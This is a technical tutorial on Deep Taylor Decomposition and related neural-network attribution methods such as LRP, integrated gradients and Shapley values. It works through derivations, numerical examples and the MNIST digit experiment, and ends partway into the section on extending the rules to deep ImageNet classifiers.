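# Deep Taylor Decomposition: attributing a neural network's output to its inputs

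## Attribution and the Taylor expansion

Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) is an attribution method, a procedure that scores each input of a model for its part in one particular output. DTD splits a neural network's output into shares, one for each input, that add up to the output. For example, it can divide the score for the class "cat" among the pixels of a photograph. An input's share is called its relevance, written R. The relevances of all inputs, usually drawn as an image, form a heatmap. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced DTD for image classifiers in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, but the method does not require image inputs.

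The practical motive for attribution is that a model can be right for bad reasons. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that medical images carry artefacts unrelated to the disease, and that a classifier trained on little data may pick up on them. Accuracy figures may not reveal this, but a heatmap might, for example by showing all the relevance in a corner of the image.

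### From linear models to neurons

Attribution is nearly trivial for a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. In general, input i contributes x_i·w_i, where w_i is its coefficient, or weight.

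The weights alone show where the next dollar should go (into the second investment, by a wide margin), but not how much money went into either. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) similarly argues that an image feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image. The product x_i·w_i accounts for both conditions.

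Most linear models also add a bias b, a constant that does not depend on any of the inputs. An attribution method can divide b evenly among the inputs or leave it out, and the choice affects whether the shares add up to the output.

A neural network consists of many small units, the neurons, each of which is almost a linear model. Neuron j takes the values x_i from the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, and adds a bias:

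z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, with z_ij = x_i·w_ij

The neuron then applies a nonlinear function. In a rectified network this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's output (its activation) is x_j = max(0, z_j). Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Stacking layers makes the network powerful, but it also means that a pixel's contribution can no longer be read directly from its weight. A pixel with a large weight may feed a neuron that outputs zero for this image, or one whose activation lowers the class score through a higher layer.

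### Expanding a function at a root point

Calculus offers a way to treat a complicated function as if it were linear. The gradient of a function f is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_p, one for each input p, and each of them measures how fast f changes when that input alone changes. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the gradient at some reference point x̃ to approximate f at the actual input x:

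f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p ∂f/∂x_p (at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + remainder

The remainder collects all the higher-order terms, most of which involve several inputs at once and so resist division among them. If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term vanishes, and what is left apart from the remainder is a sum with one term per input. Those terms are the relevances:

R_p = ∂f/∂x_p (at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

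For a linear model without bias, expanding at the origin gives x_p·w_p again. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the general case with a classifier that detects buildings. Given a photograph of a building, a good root point x̃ would be the same photograph with the building blurred away and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, and the gradient weights each of its pixels by how strongly the classifier responds to that pixel.

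The meaning of the root depends on what an output of zero means. In DTD the function is never negative, and zero means the object is absent. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had earlier used the same expansion for classifiers with signed outputs, where zero marks the boundary between "yes" and "no", the point of greatest uncertainty.

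The attribution depends heavily on which root is chosen, even for a single neuron. Let f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), which outputs 3 for the input (3, 2). Every point on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 is a root, and the gradient just on the active side of that line is (2, −1).

- The nearest root is (1.8, 2.6), and it gives relevances of 2.4 and 0.6.
- Lowering x₁ alone leads to the root (1.5, 2) and relevances of 3 and 0.
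- Raising x₂ alone leads to the root (3, 5) and relevances of 0 and 3.

Each of these decompositions adds up to 3, because the neuron is exactly linear on its active side and the expansion has no remainder. But the share assigned to x₁ ranges from all of the output to none of it. At the nearest root, x₂ has positive relevance despite its negative weight, because x₂ is lower at the input than at the root, and lowering x₂ raises the output.

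### Conservative, positive, consistent

Montavon and colleagues define two properties that a heatmap should have. It is *conservative* if the relevances sum to the output, Σ_p R_p = f(x), for every input x, and *positive* if no relevance is ever negative. A heatmap with both properties is *consistent*. When f(x) = 0, there is no object to explain, and every relevance in a consistent heatmap is zero because there are no negative relevances to cancel out positive ones.

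Conservation is a reasonable requirement if the goal is to divide up the output. Positivity is a stronger one, because it assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object the network has detected. Ancona and colleagues criticise DTD for this assumption, and left it out of their comparison partly for that reason. In a test on handwritten digits, they set pixels to zero in the order of their attributions. The output rose when they removed pixels with negative scores, as it should if those pixels had been lowering it.

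A heatmap can be conservative and positive without being meaningful, as Montavon and colleagues show with two deliberately useless examples. The first gives each of the d pixels the same share, R_p = f(x)/d. The second gives all of f(x) to the first pixel and zero to the rest. Both heatmaps are conservative and positive for every image and every network, but neither depends on where the object is. The paper concludes that nobody can fully specify the properties that make a heatmap meaningful. The missing requirements have to come from the choice of a particular algorithm, ideally one with a mathematical derivation, and consistency then serves as a check on the result.

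### Why one expansion does not work for a deep network

For a smooth function, the Taylor expansion at the nearest root x̃ gives a positive heatmap, because the gradient there points in the same direction as x − x̃ and the products of their components are never negative. The heatmap is not generally conservative, because the remainder may be large. For a deep network, even finding the root is difficult.

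The nearest root is the point ξ closest to x, within the permitted range of inputs, where f(ξ) = 0. Finding it is a minimisation problem with no general formula for the solution, so each image needs its own step-by-step search that evaluates the network and its gradient at every step. Because the problem may not be convex, the search may also get stuck before it reaches the nearest root.

Even if the search finds a root, the root may be useless. Bach and colleagues noted that a local search can end at an image that looks the same to a person as the original. These near-copies are adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that greatly alter a network's output. Samek and colleagues explain in their 2020 review that they are easy to reach because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels that can each change slightly, and the small effects accumulate. The difference x − x̃ is then a faint speckle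 spread over the picture, when it should mark an object such as a building. Bach and colleagues considered searching instead along the straight line from x to its closest neighbour in another class. But natural images are sparse in the space of all possible pixel values, so the line soon passes through images unlike any in the data.

The gradient of a deep rectified network jumps from one value to another as the input changes, and in the worst case the number of jumps can grow exponentially with depth. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, an image classifier, the gradient varied far more quickly than the output for "barbell". An explanation that relies on the gradient at a single point is therefore noisy. Samek and colleagues add that a deep network's output mixes effects that are local to a few inputs with effects that hold almost everywhere,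 so there may be no root from which a first-order expansion gives the right value.

### The other attribution methods

Most rival methods avoid the search for a nearest root, each at some cost.

**Sensitivity analysis** scores each input variable x_p by the squared derivative (∂f/∂x_p)², evaluated at the input x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the absolute value of the derivative instead and called the result a saliency map. Montavon and colleagues show that the squared version is a Taylor expansion at a point x̃ infinitesimally close to x. Nearly all of the output stays in the term f(x̃), which is not attributed to any input variable. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

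**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the input, x_p·∂f/∂x_p. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The method fails where the function is flat. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the method assigns x zero attribution even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

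**Integrated gradients**, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), fixes this. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies the average by x − x′. The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls completeness, which is the same as conservation when the baseline's output is zero. Each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

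**Guided backpropagation** modifies the backward pass that computes a gradient. The ordinary pass blocks the signal at every ReLU that is switched off. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) proposed also blocking it wherever the signal arriving from the layer above is negative. This produces sharp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the network's function, and its values do not sum to any particular quantity.

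**Shapley-value methods** come from the theory of cost sharing. They switch the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value, record how much the output changes at each step, and average each input's contribution over all possible orders. There are n! orders for n inputs, so only sampled approximations are feasible for images.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rest on axioms that rule out the two useless heatmaps, which consistency did not, but the axioms still leave a choice between methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists completeness and "dummy", an axiom under which an input with no effect on the function scores zero. Both heatmaps break the dummy axiom. To show the remaining choice, Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients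 gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if their layers are arranged differently. Methods that pass scores down through the layers, such as DTD, are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. Whether this matters depends on whether the explanation is supposed to be about the function or the network that computes it.

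### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the aim of DTD

The method closest to DTD is **layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts with the output as the relevance of the top neuron and passes relevance down one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it, and each neuron i below adds up what it receives. The formula for the division is a propagation rule. The ε-rule divides in proportion to the contributions z_ij:

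R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j ± ε) · R_j

The small constant ε takes the sign of z_j and keeps the fraction from exploding when z_j is near zero, at the cost of absorbing some relevance. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i′ z_i′j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i′ z_i′j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts. (This is the later convention. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so the same rule can appear with β of the opposite sign.)

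The methods give the following results for the earlier neuron, f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), at the input (3, 2), where its output is 3. Methods that need a baseline use zero.

| Method | R₁ | R₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor expansion at the nearest root | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
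| Shapley values | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| LRP, ε-rule with ε near 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Gradient × input and the ε-rule give the same attributions here, as they do in rectified networks generally. Their attributions sum to 1 more than the output because neither method assigns the bias of −1 to an input.

The table also shows how much freedom LRP leaves. Bach and colleagues defined it as a set of constraints, chiefly that relevance should be conserved from layer to layer, and said that different algorithms with different results could satisfy them. Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 in 2016 because these values give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but a heatmap's appearance is weak evidence that it is accurate.

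DTD set out to supply the missing derivation. The row for α = 1 and β = 0 hints at how. Its relevances, 3 and 0, are exactly those of the Taylor expansion at the root (1.5, 2), which one reaches by lowering x₁ alone. So at least one heuristic rule is, for this neuron, a Taylor expansion at a particular root. Montavon and colleagues turned the observation into a method: leave the network's whole function alone and make a small expansion at every neuron. At each step DTD treats the relevance R_j as a function of the activations x_i in the layer below, picks a root of that function, and passes the first-order terms down as relevances. If every small expansion is conservative, the total is the same in all layers,

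f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

and if every one is positive, so is the final heatmap. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) credits DTD with having given LRP its theoretical foundations. The credit depends on an assumption that Montavon and colleagues state at the outset, that R_j really is a function of the activations below it and that this function has a root nearby. In a network with a single hidden layer, one can verify both by hand.

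## A one-layer network that detects digits: deriving the rules

Montavon and colleagues derive their propagation rules on a small network with one hidden layer. The hidden neurons detect features in the input, and a single output neuron adds up their activations:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j), with b_j ≤ 0 for every j

x_k = Σ_j x_j

Combining several activations into one number is usually called pooling, so this is a detection-pooling network. Training sets the weights w_ij and biases b_j. The output neuron has no weights of its own.

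### What the assumptions provide

The ReLU keeps every hidden activation at zero or above, so their sum is never negative either, as DTD requires.

The condition on the biases guarantees that the network has a root at the origin. If every input is zero, only the bias is left in each hidden neuron, and the ReLU turns a bias of zero or less into zero. Montavon and colleagues impose the condition for this reason. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the gradient at the origin is zero when the biases are strictly negative.

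The output is a sum over the hidden neurons, so each neuron's contribution doesn't depend on the others. DTD can therefore expand each hidden neuron separately, as a function of the inputs alone.

These assumptions also limit which networks the derivation covers. No hidden neuron can lower the output, so evidence against the object can only act by reducing a hidden neuron's activation through negative weights in the first layer. Meeting the bias condition also means constraining the model during training for the sake of the explanation. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends this constraint and adds that negative biases leave fewer neurons active, which makes the relevance in each layer easier to disentangle.

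### From the output to the hidden neurons

The procedure starts by setting the relevance of the output neuron to the output itself, R_k = x_k = Σ_j x_j. This is a function of the hidden activations, and its roots are the points where Σ_j x̃_j = 0. There are infinitely many such points, but hidden activations cannot be negative, so the only one the network could produce has every x̃_j equal to zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each x_j is 1, and the Taylor term for neuron j is

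R_j = 1·(x_j − 0) = x_j

So each hidden neuron's relevance is its activation. These relevances are never negative, and they add up to the output. Only one root was available, so this step required no choice.

R_j is therefore a known function of the inputs, R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j). This formula is exact here, but in a deeper network DTD has to assume a similar one.

Even with one input, expanding each neuron separately can capture output that a single expansion of the whole network misses. Suppose that x = 4 feeds two hidden neurons, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 3). They output 3 and 1, so the network outputs their sum, 4. The nearest root of the whole network is x̃ = 1. Just above that point, only max(0, x − 1) is active and the slope is 1, so expanding there gives 1·(4 − 1) = 3. The missing 1 is in the remainder, because the slope doubles once x passes 3. DTD instead expands max(0,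 x − 1) at 1 and max(0, x − 3) at 3, which gives 3 and 1, the full output of 4.

In a single Taylor expansion of this kind of network, the first-order terms, which are the amounts attributed to the inputs, never add up to more than the output. This is because each hidden neuron is a convex function of the inputs (its graph only bends upwards), so the output is convex too, and a tangent to a convex function never lies above it.

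A drawback of separate expansions is that every active hidden neuron has its own root. A DTD heatmap is therefore a sum of comparisons with many different reference inputs, and there is generally no single reference image x̃ that shows the original picture without the object.

### From a hidden neuron to the inputs

If hidden neuron j outputs zero, the input x is already a root of R_j, so x − x̃ = 0 and the neuron passes no relevance down.

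If neuron j is active, its roots closest to hand lie on the plane where Σ_i x̃_i·w_ij + b_j = 0. To pick one of them, DTD starts at x and moves along a straight line until it reaches the plane:

x̃_i = x_i − t·v_i

Here v is the search direction, which can differ between hidden neurons, and t is the distance along it. Substituting this into the equation of the plane gives t = R_j / Σ_i v_i·w_ij.

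The expansion also needs the derivative of R_j at the root. The root lies exactly at the hinge of the ReLU, where the slope changes from zero to w_ij, and so strictly speaking there is no derivative there. In their own restatement of the argument, Sixt and Landgraf note that DTD takes the value from the active side, w_ij. Neuron j then passes w_ij·(x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij·t·v_i to input i. Inserting t and adding up over all hidden neurons gives the general rule:

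R_i = Σ_j [v_i·w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′·w_i′j]·R_j

All the rules in this section are special cases, and several of their properties follow directly from this form.

For each neuron j, the fractions in square brackets add up to 1, so the rule is conservative for every search direction except those parallel to the plane, for which the denominator is zero.

Positivity is harder to satisfy. It holds if v_i·w_ij is never negative. This means that the move from x to the root may lower inputs with positive weights and raise inputs with negative weights, but not the reverse, because that would increase the neuron's activation.

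The length of v cancels out, so only its direction matters. Expanding R_j at any point on the active side of the plane leaves no remainder, but only expanding at a root passes all the relevance down to the inputs. Expanding halfway to the root would leave half of R_j in the constant term.

### Four search directions

Montavon and colleagues choose the search direction according to the input domain, the set of values the inputs can take. The root should be in the domain, because an input that could never occur is a poor reference point. In the table, w_ij⁺ and w_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight, and l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values input i can take.

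| Rule | Search direction v_i | Neuron j divides R_j in proportion to | Input domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | w_ij | w_ij² | All real numbers |
| z | x_i | x_i·w_ij | Any of those listed here |
| z⁺ | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | x_i·w_ij⁺ | Zero or above, such as ReLU activations |
| z^B | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − h_i if w_ij < 0 | x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻ | Between l_i ≤ 0 and h_i ≥ 0, such as pixels |

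**The w²-rule** uses the nearest root. The shortest way from a point to a plane is at right angles to it, and for the plane of neuron j that is the direction of the weights. Putting v_i = w_ij into the general rule gives

R_i = Σ_j [w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²]·R_j

The fraction does not depend on x_i, so each hidden neuron always divides its relevance among the inputs in the same proportions. Two images still get different heatmaps because their hidden relevances R_j differ. The rule resembles older measures of how important a network's input variables are, which used the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

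The rule is meant for unrestricted inputs because the nearest root may lie outside a smaller domain. For a neuron with weights (1, −1, 0.5), bias −0.5 and input (2, 0, 0), the output is 1.5 and the nearest root is (1.33, 0.67, −0.33). If the inputs are ReLU activations, they can't be negative, so the value −0.33 puts this root outside the domain.

**The z-rule** moves from x straight towards the origin, which scales all the inputs down by the same factor. Because b_j ≤ 0, neuron j outputs zero at the origin, so there must be a root somewhere on the way. With v_i = x_i and z_ij = x_i·w_ij, the rule is

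R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j]·R_j

This is the ε-rule of LRP without the ε and with the bias left out of the denominator. It can produce negative relevance. For an active neuron, Σ_i′ z_i′j equals R_j − b_j, which is positive under the bias condition. The fraction therefore has the same sign as z_ij, so every input with a negative contribution to an active neuron receives negative relevance from it. In the root search, scaling down such an input raises the neuron's activation, so the other inputs must lower it further to reach the root. The z-rule is conservative but not positive, and Montavon and colleagues prove consistency only for the other three rules.

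**The z⁺-rule** avoids this by holding the inputs with negative weights fixed and scaling down only those with positive weights. At the far end of the line, the inputs with positive weights have all reached zero. What remains is Σ_i x_i·w_ij⁻ + b_j, which is zero or negative if the inputs are not negative, so the line must contain a root. Every point on it is also in the domain, because scaling a non-negative number down towards zero cannot make it negative. The rule is

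R_i = Σ_j [z_ij⁺ / Σ_i′ z_i′j⁺]·R_j, with z_ij⁺ = x_i·w_ij⁺

For non-negative inputs, this rule is the αβ-rule of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, so the match we saw earlier for a single neuron holds for every network of this form.

The derivation can fail if the bias is positive. With the input (2, 1, 1) and a bias of 2, the same neuron outputs 3.5. The far end of the line is then (0, 1, 0), where the neuron still outputs 1. The line meets the plane only beyond that point, at (−0.8, 1, −0.4), which is outside the domain. The formula would still return relevances that look normal.

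**The z^B-rule** is for inputs with a lower and an upper limit. The B stands for the box that these limits form. The line runs from x towards the corner of the box where each input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and each input with a negative weight is at its highest. No other allowed input gives the neuron a smaller weighted sum. That sum, Σ_i (l_i·w_ij⁺ + h_i·w_ij⁻) + b_j, has no positive terms, because l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, and so the line contains a root. The rule is

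R_i = Σ_j [(z_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_i′ (z_i′j − l_i′·w_i′j⁺ − h_i′·w_i′j⁻)]·R_j

The z^B-rule can assign relevance to an input because its value is low. Suppose a hidden neuron has a negative weight on some pixel. If the pixel is black, the neuron's activation is higher than if the pixel were white, and the rule assigns the black pixel relevance for the difference.

### Why three of the rules are consistent

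The general rule already ensures conservation, so Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j = f(x) whenever the denominators are not zero. Since R_j is never negative, positivity also holds if the numerators are never negative.

- For the w²-rule the numerator is a square.
- For the z⁺-rule it is x_i·w_ij⁺, a product of two non-negative numbers if x_i ≥ 0.
- For the z^B-rule, splitting w_ij into its two parts turns the numerator into (x_i − l_i)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i)·w_ij⁻. The first product has two non-negative factors. The second has two factors that are zero or negative, so it is not negative either.

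Each rule is undefined when its denominator is zero. Since no numerator is negative, all of them must then be zero. For the w²-rule, this means that every weight is zero, so the neuron outputs max(0, b_j) = 0. For the z⁺-rule, no input makes a positive contribution and the bias cannot make one either, so the output is again zero. For the z^B-rule, every input with a non-zero weight must be at its least favourable limit. The neuron therefore gives the same output at x as at the far corner of the box, which is zero. In each case R_j = 0, so there is no relevance to divide among the inputs.

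This last step requires the bias condition because a neuron with a positive bias could be active even when no input contributed to its activation. A conservative rule would then have to assign the neuron's relevance to inputs that contributed nothing.

The proofs cover every network of this form, whatever its weights. They say nothing about which of the three rules to use.

### One neuron, four answers

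The same neuron, with weights w = (1, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5, now receives the input x = (2, 1, 1). The three contributions are 2, −1 and 0.5, and together with the bias they give an output of 1. We assume that each input can take values from 0 to 2.

For the z⁺-rule, the search direction is v = (2, 0, 1), because the second input has a negative weight and stays fixed. Then Σ_i v_i·w_i = 2·1 + 1·0.5 = 2.5, and t = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The root is (2, 1, 1) − 0.4·(2, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1, 0.6), which satisfies 1.2 − 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The relevances are 2/2.5 = 0.8, 0 and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The other rules follow the same steps.

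| Rule | Search direction | Root | Distance from x | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | (1, −1, 0.5) | (1.56, 1.44, 0.78) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| z^B, limits 0 and 2 | (2, −1, 1) | (1.43, 1.29, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| z⁺ | (2, 0, 1) | (1.2, 1, 0.6) | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| z | (2, 1, 1) | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.63 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. But x₂ has as large a share as x₁ under the w²-rule, no share under the z⁺-rule, and a negative share under the z-rule. The order of importance also changes, with x₂ ranking above x₃ under the z^B-rule and below it under the z⁺-rule.

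The input domain does not determine which root to use, because all four roots lie between 0 and 2 in every coordinate and are therefore admissible for the same neuron and input. Sixt and Landgraf make this point in general and conclude that there is no principled way to pick a root. Choosing the nearest admissible root would select the root of the w²-rule here, but Montavon and colleagues drop that criterion for restricted domains, where the nearest root can be hard to find, and search along a convenient line instead.

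The search direction determines how the total given by the Taylor expansion is divided among the inputs. The z⁺-rule compares the input with one in which everything that excites the neuron is weaker, while the w²-rule compares it with the closest input that switches the neuron off. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things about x₂.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) interprets the choice of root as an assumption about the data. It models an input x as the sum of a signal, which carries the information the neuron extracts, and a distractor, which the weights cancel out. Choosing a root x̃ then means treating x̃ as the distractor and x − x̃ as the signal. Under the z-rule, the whole input counts as signal, while under the w²-rule, the signal lies in the direction of the weights.

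Neither assumption holds in their example, a linear neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias. The signal lies along (1, 0). The distractor lies along (1, 1), so the weights cancel it. If the signal has strength 1 and the distractor strength 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Only the first input carries signal, so by the standard of Kindermans and colleagues the correct attribution is (1, 0). The z-rule gives (3, −2) and the w²-rule gives (0.5, 0.5).

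The z⁺-rule does give (1, 0), but only by luck. The same input (3, 2) could come from a signal of strength 1 along (0, −1) and a distractor of strength 3 along (1, 1), in which case the correct attribution would be (0, 1). Both cases have the same input, weights and output, so no rule that uses only these can be right in both. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal direction from data in PatternAttribution, their variant of DTD.

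Whether this counts against the z-rule depends on what an attribution is supposed to describe. An earlier paper, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016), proves that the z-rule is the same as gradient × input in a rectified network if the bias counts as one more input with the constant value 1. For the worked neuron, this version assigns 2, −1 and 0.5 to the inputs and −0.5 to the bias. The paper accepts the result as a valid decomposition of the function the network computes, but criticizes the z-rule for not accounting for noise in the data. On handwritten digits, the z-rule's heatmaps were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased.

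Some rules also depend on how the inputs are coded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two digit classifiers with identical weights. One took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0, and its first-layer biases compensated for the shift. The two networks produced the same output for every image, but DTD with the root at zero produced different heatmaps. When the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the heatmap.

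For example, if we subtract 1 from every input of the worked neuron, so that x = (1, 0, 0), and change the bias from −0.5 to 0, the output is still 1, but the z-rule now gives (1, 0, 0) instead of (1.33, −0.67, 0.33). The w²-rule is unaffected because its fractions do not contain the inputs. The z^B-rule is also unaffected, provided that its limits move with the data, from 0 and 2 to −1 and 1. This is a good argument for using the z^B-rule rather than the z-rule on image pixels, because the numbers that represent black and white are a matter of convention.

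### The digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They placed two digits side by side in an image of 28 × 56 pixels and trained a detection-pooling network with 400 hidden neurons to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The other digit was a distractor from 4 to 9. (This one-layer experiment is in the 2015 version of the paper. For the 2017 journal version, Montavon and colleagues kept only a test with two layers.)

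The network learned to output 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 if there was none. Training minimised the squared difference between target and output over 300,000 steps of 20 images each, and kept all biases at zero or below. The first demonstration of DTD therefore explained a network trained by regression, although the task is classification. Montavon and colleagues chose this set-up so that all positive examples would have about the same total relevance to distribute, and negative examples would have as little as possible. It also gives zero a clear meaning, "no digit to detect", which it lacks in most regression problems.

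Pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. These are the limits l_i and h_i in the z^B-rule. The z⁺-rule would be unsuitable for this layer because black pixels have negative values, which could make x_i·w_ij⁺ negative.

Montavon and colleagues compared the w²-rule, the z^B-rule, sensitivity analysis and a Taylor expansion of the whole network at its nearest root. For the Taylor expansion, they searched for the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value, rather than requiring an exact root. For each method, they plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output and counted how often pixel relevances of each size and sign occurred.

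| Method | Do the relevances add up to the output? | Are they positive? | Appearance of the heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity analysis | No | Yes | Unbalanced and incomplete, with considerable relevance at the empty border |
| Nearest-root Taylor | No, a large fraction is missing | Mostly | Selective, not fully complete |
| DTD, w²-rule | Yes | Yes | Similar to nearest-root Taylor, but blurred and slightly misaligned |
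| DTD, z^B-rule | Yes | Yes | Blurred, but complete and well aligned with the digit |

The proofs guarantee the two "yes" entries for each DTD rule, because the network satisfies all their conditions. These entries confirm that the implementation is correct. Sensitivity analysis predictably failed to conserve relevance, because squared derivatives are not shares of the output.

Nearest-root Taylor lost much more relevance than its stopping rule alone would suggest. Stopping the search early leaves up to a tenth of the output unassigned, and convexity explains the rest. By the time the search reaches a point where the output is close to zero, many of the hidden neurons that were active for the original image have switched off, so the gradient at that point no longer includes them. This is the one-input example from above with up to 400 hinges instead of two. Relevance is therefore lost even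 in a shallow network where a root certainly exists.

The difference between the two DTD heatmaps also follows from the formulas. The w²-rule spreads each hidden neuron's relevance over the pixels according to the neuron's squared weights, regardless of where the digit's strokes are. The z^B-rule also uses the pixel values, so its heatmaps follow the strokes more closely. The z^B-rule also spread relevance over more pixels than the nearest-root method, with fewer extreme values.

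All four methods assigned most of the relevance to the digit that the network had to detect. This is the experiment's only evidence on whether the heatmaps are meaningful, and it is the least precise result because it comes from looking at example heatmaps. The position of the target digit is known for every image, so the share of relevance in the correct half could have been measured. The result also does little to distinguish the methods on this point, because sensitivity analysis placed most of its relevance on the target digit too.

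Montavon and colleagues also compared DTD with the heuristic rules of LRP on the digit networks. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produced a lot of negative relevance. Depending on the parameters, LRP left some relevance on the distractor digit or put negative relevance on black areas. DTD needed no such parameters, and its heatmaps looked similar in every setting. But across all the networks compared, including two large image classifiers, the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to place very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and leave explaining them to future work.

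## ImageNet classifiers: extending the rules to deep networks

In the one-layer digit network, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which gives an exact formula to expand. A deeper network has no such formula. For example, a neuron halfway up an image classifier might respond to pointed ears. Its activation depends only on the picture, but its relevance for the class "cat" also depends on how the higher layers use that activation. If nothing else in the picture looks like a cat, the neuron may have little relevance.

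A neuron's relevance is still a function of the activations in the layer below it. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues point out that this holds because the forward pass to the output and the backward pass that returns relevance to the neuron are both deterministic. But the function runs through all the higher layers twice, once in each direction, so searching for its root would bring back the problems of expanding the whole network at once.

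Montavon and colleagues therefore replace it with a relevance model, a simple function that approximates a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. They propose two such models, both with the same form as the one-layer network so that its propagation rules apply again.

Both models assume a stack of detection-pooling layers. Neurons i feed detection neurons j. Each pooling neuron k combines a group of these detection neurons and feeds the detection neurons l of the next layer. Once relevance has reached l and k, the task is to pass R_k down to j and then to i.

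### A model trained to predict relevance

The min-max relevance model is a small extra network that learns to predict R_k:

y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·v_ij + a_j), with a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l·v_lj + e_j)

R̂_k = Σ_j y_j

The neurons y_j are separate from the classifier and have their own weights v_ij and v_lj and constants e_j. Training adjusts these to minimise the average of (R̂_k − R_k)² over the data. The target R_k comes from applying the z⁺-rule in the layer above.

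The bias a_j carries information from the higher layers. If no relevant neuron l matches the feature that y_j detects, a_j can be negative enough to keep y_j at zero. In the example, this would stop the model from assigning relevance to ears when the higher layers have found no cat. The minimum in the formula keeps a_j at or below zero, the condition that guaranteed a root in the one-layer network.

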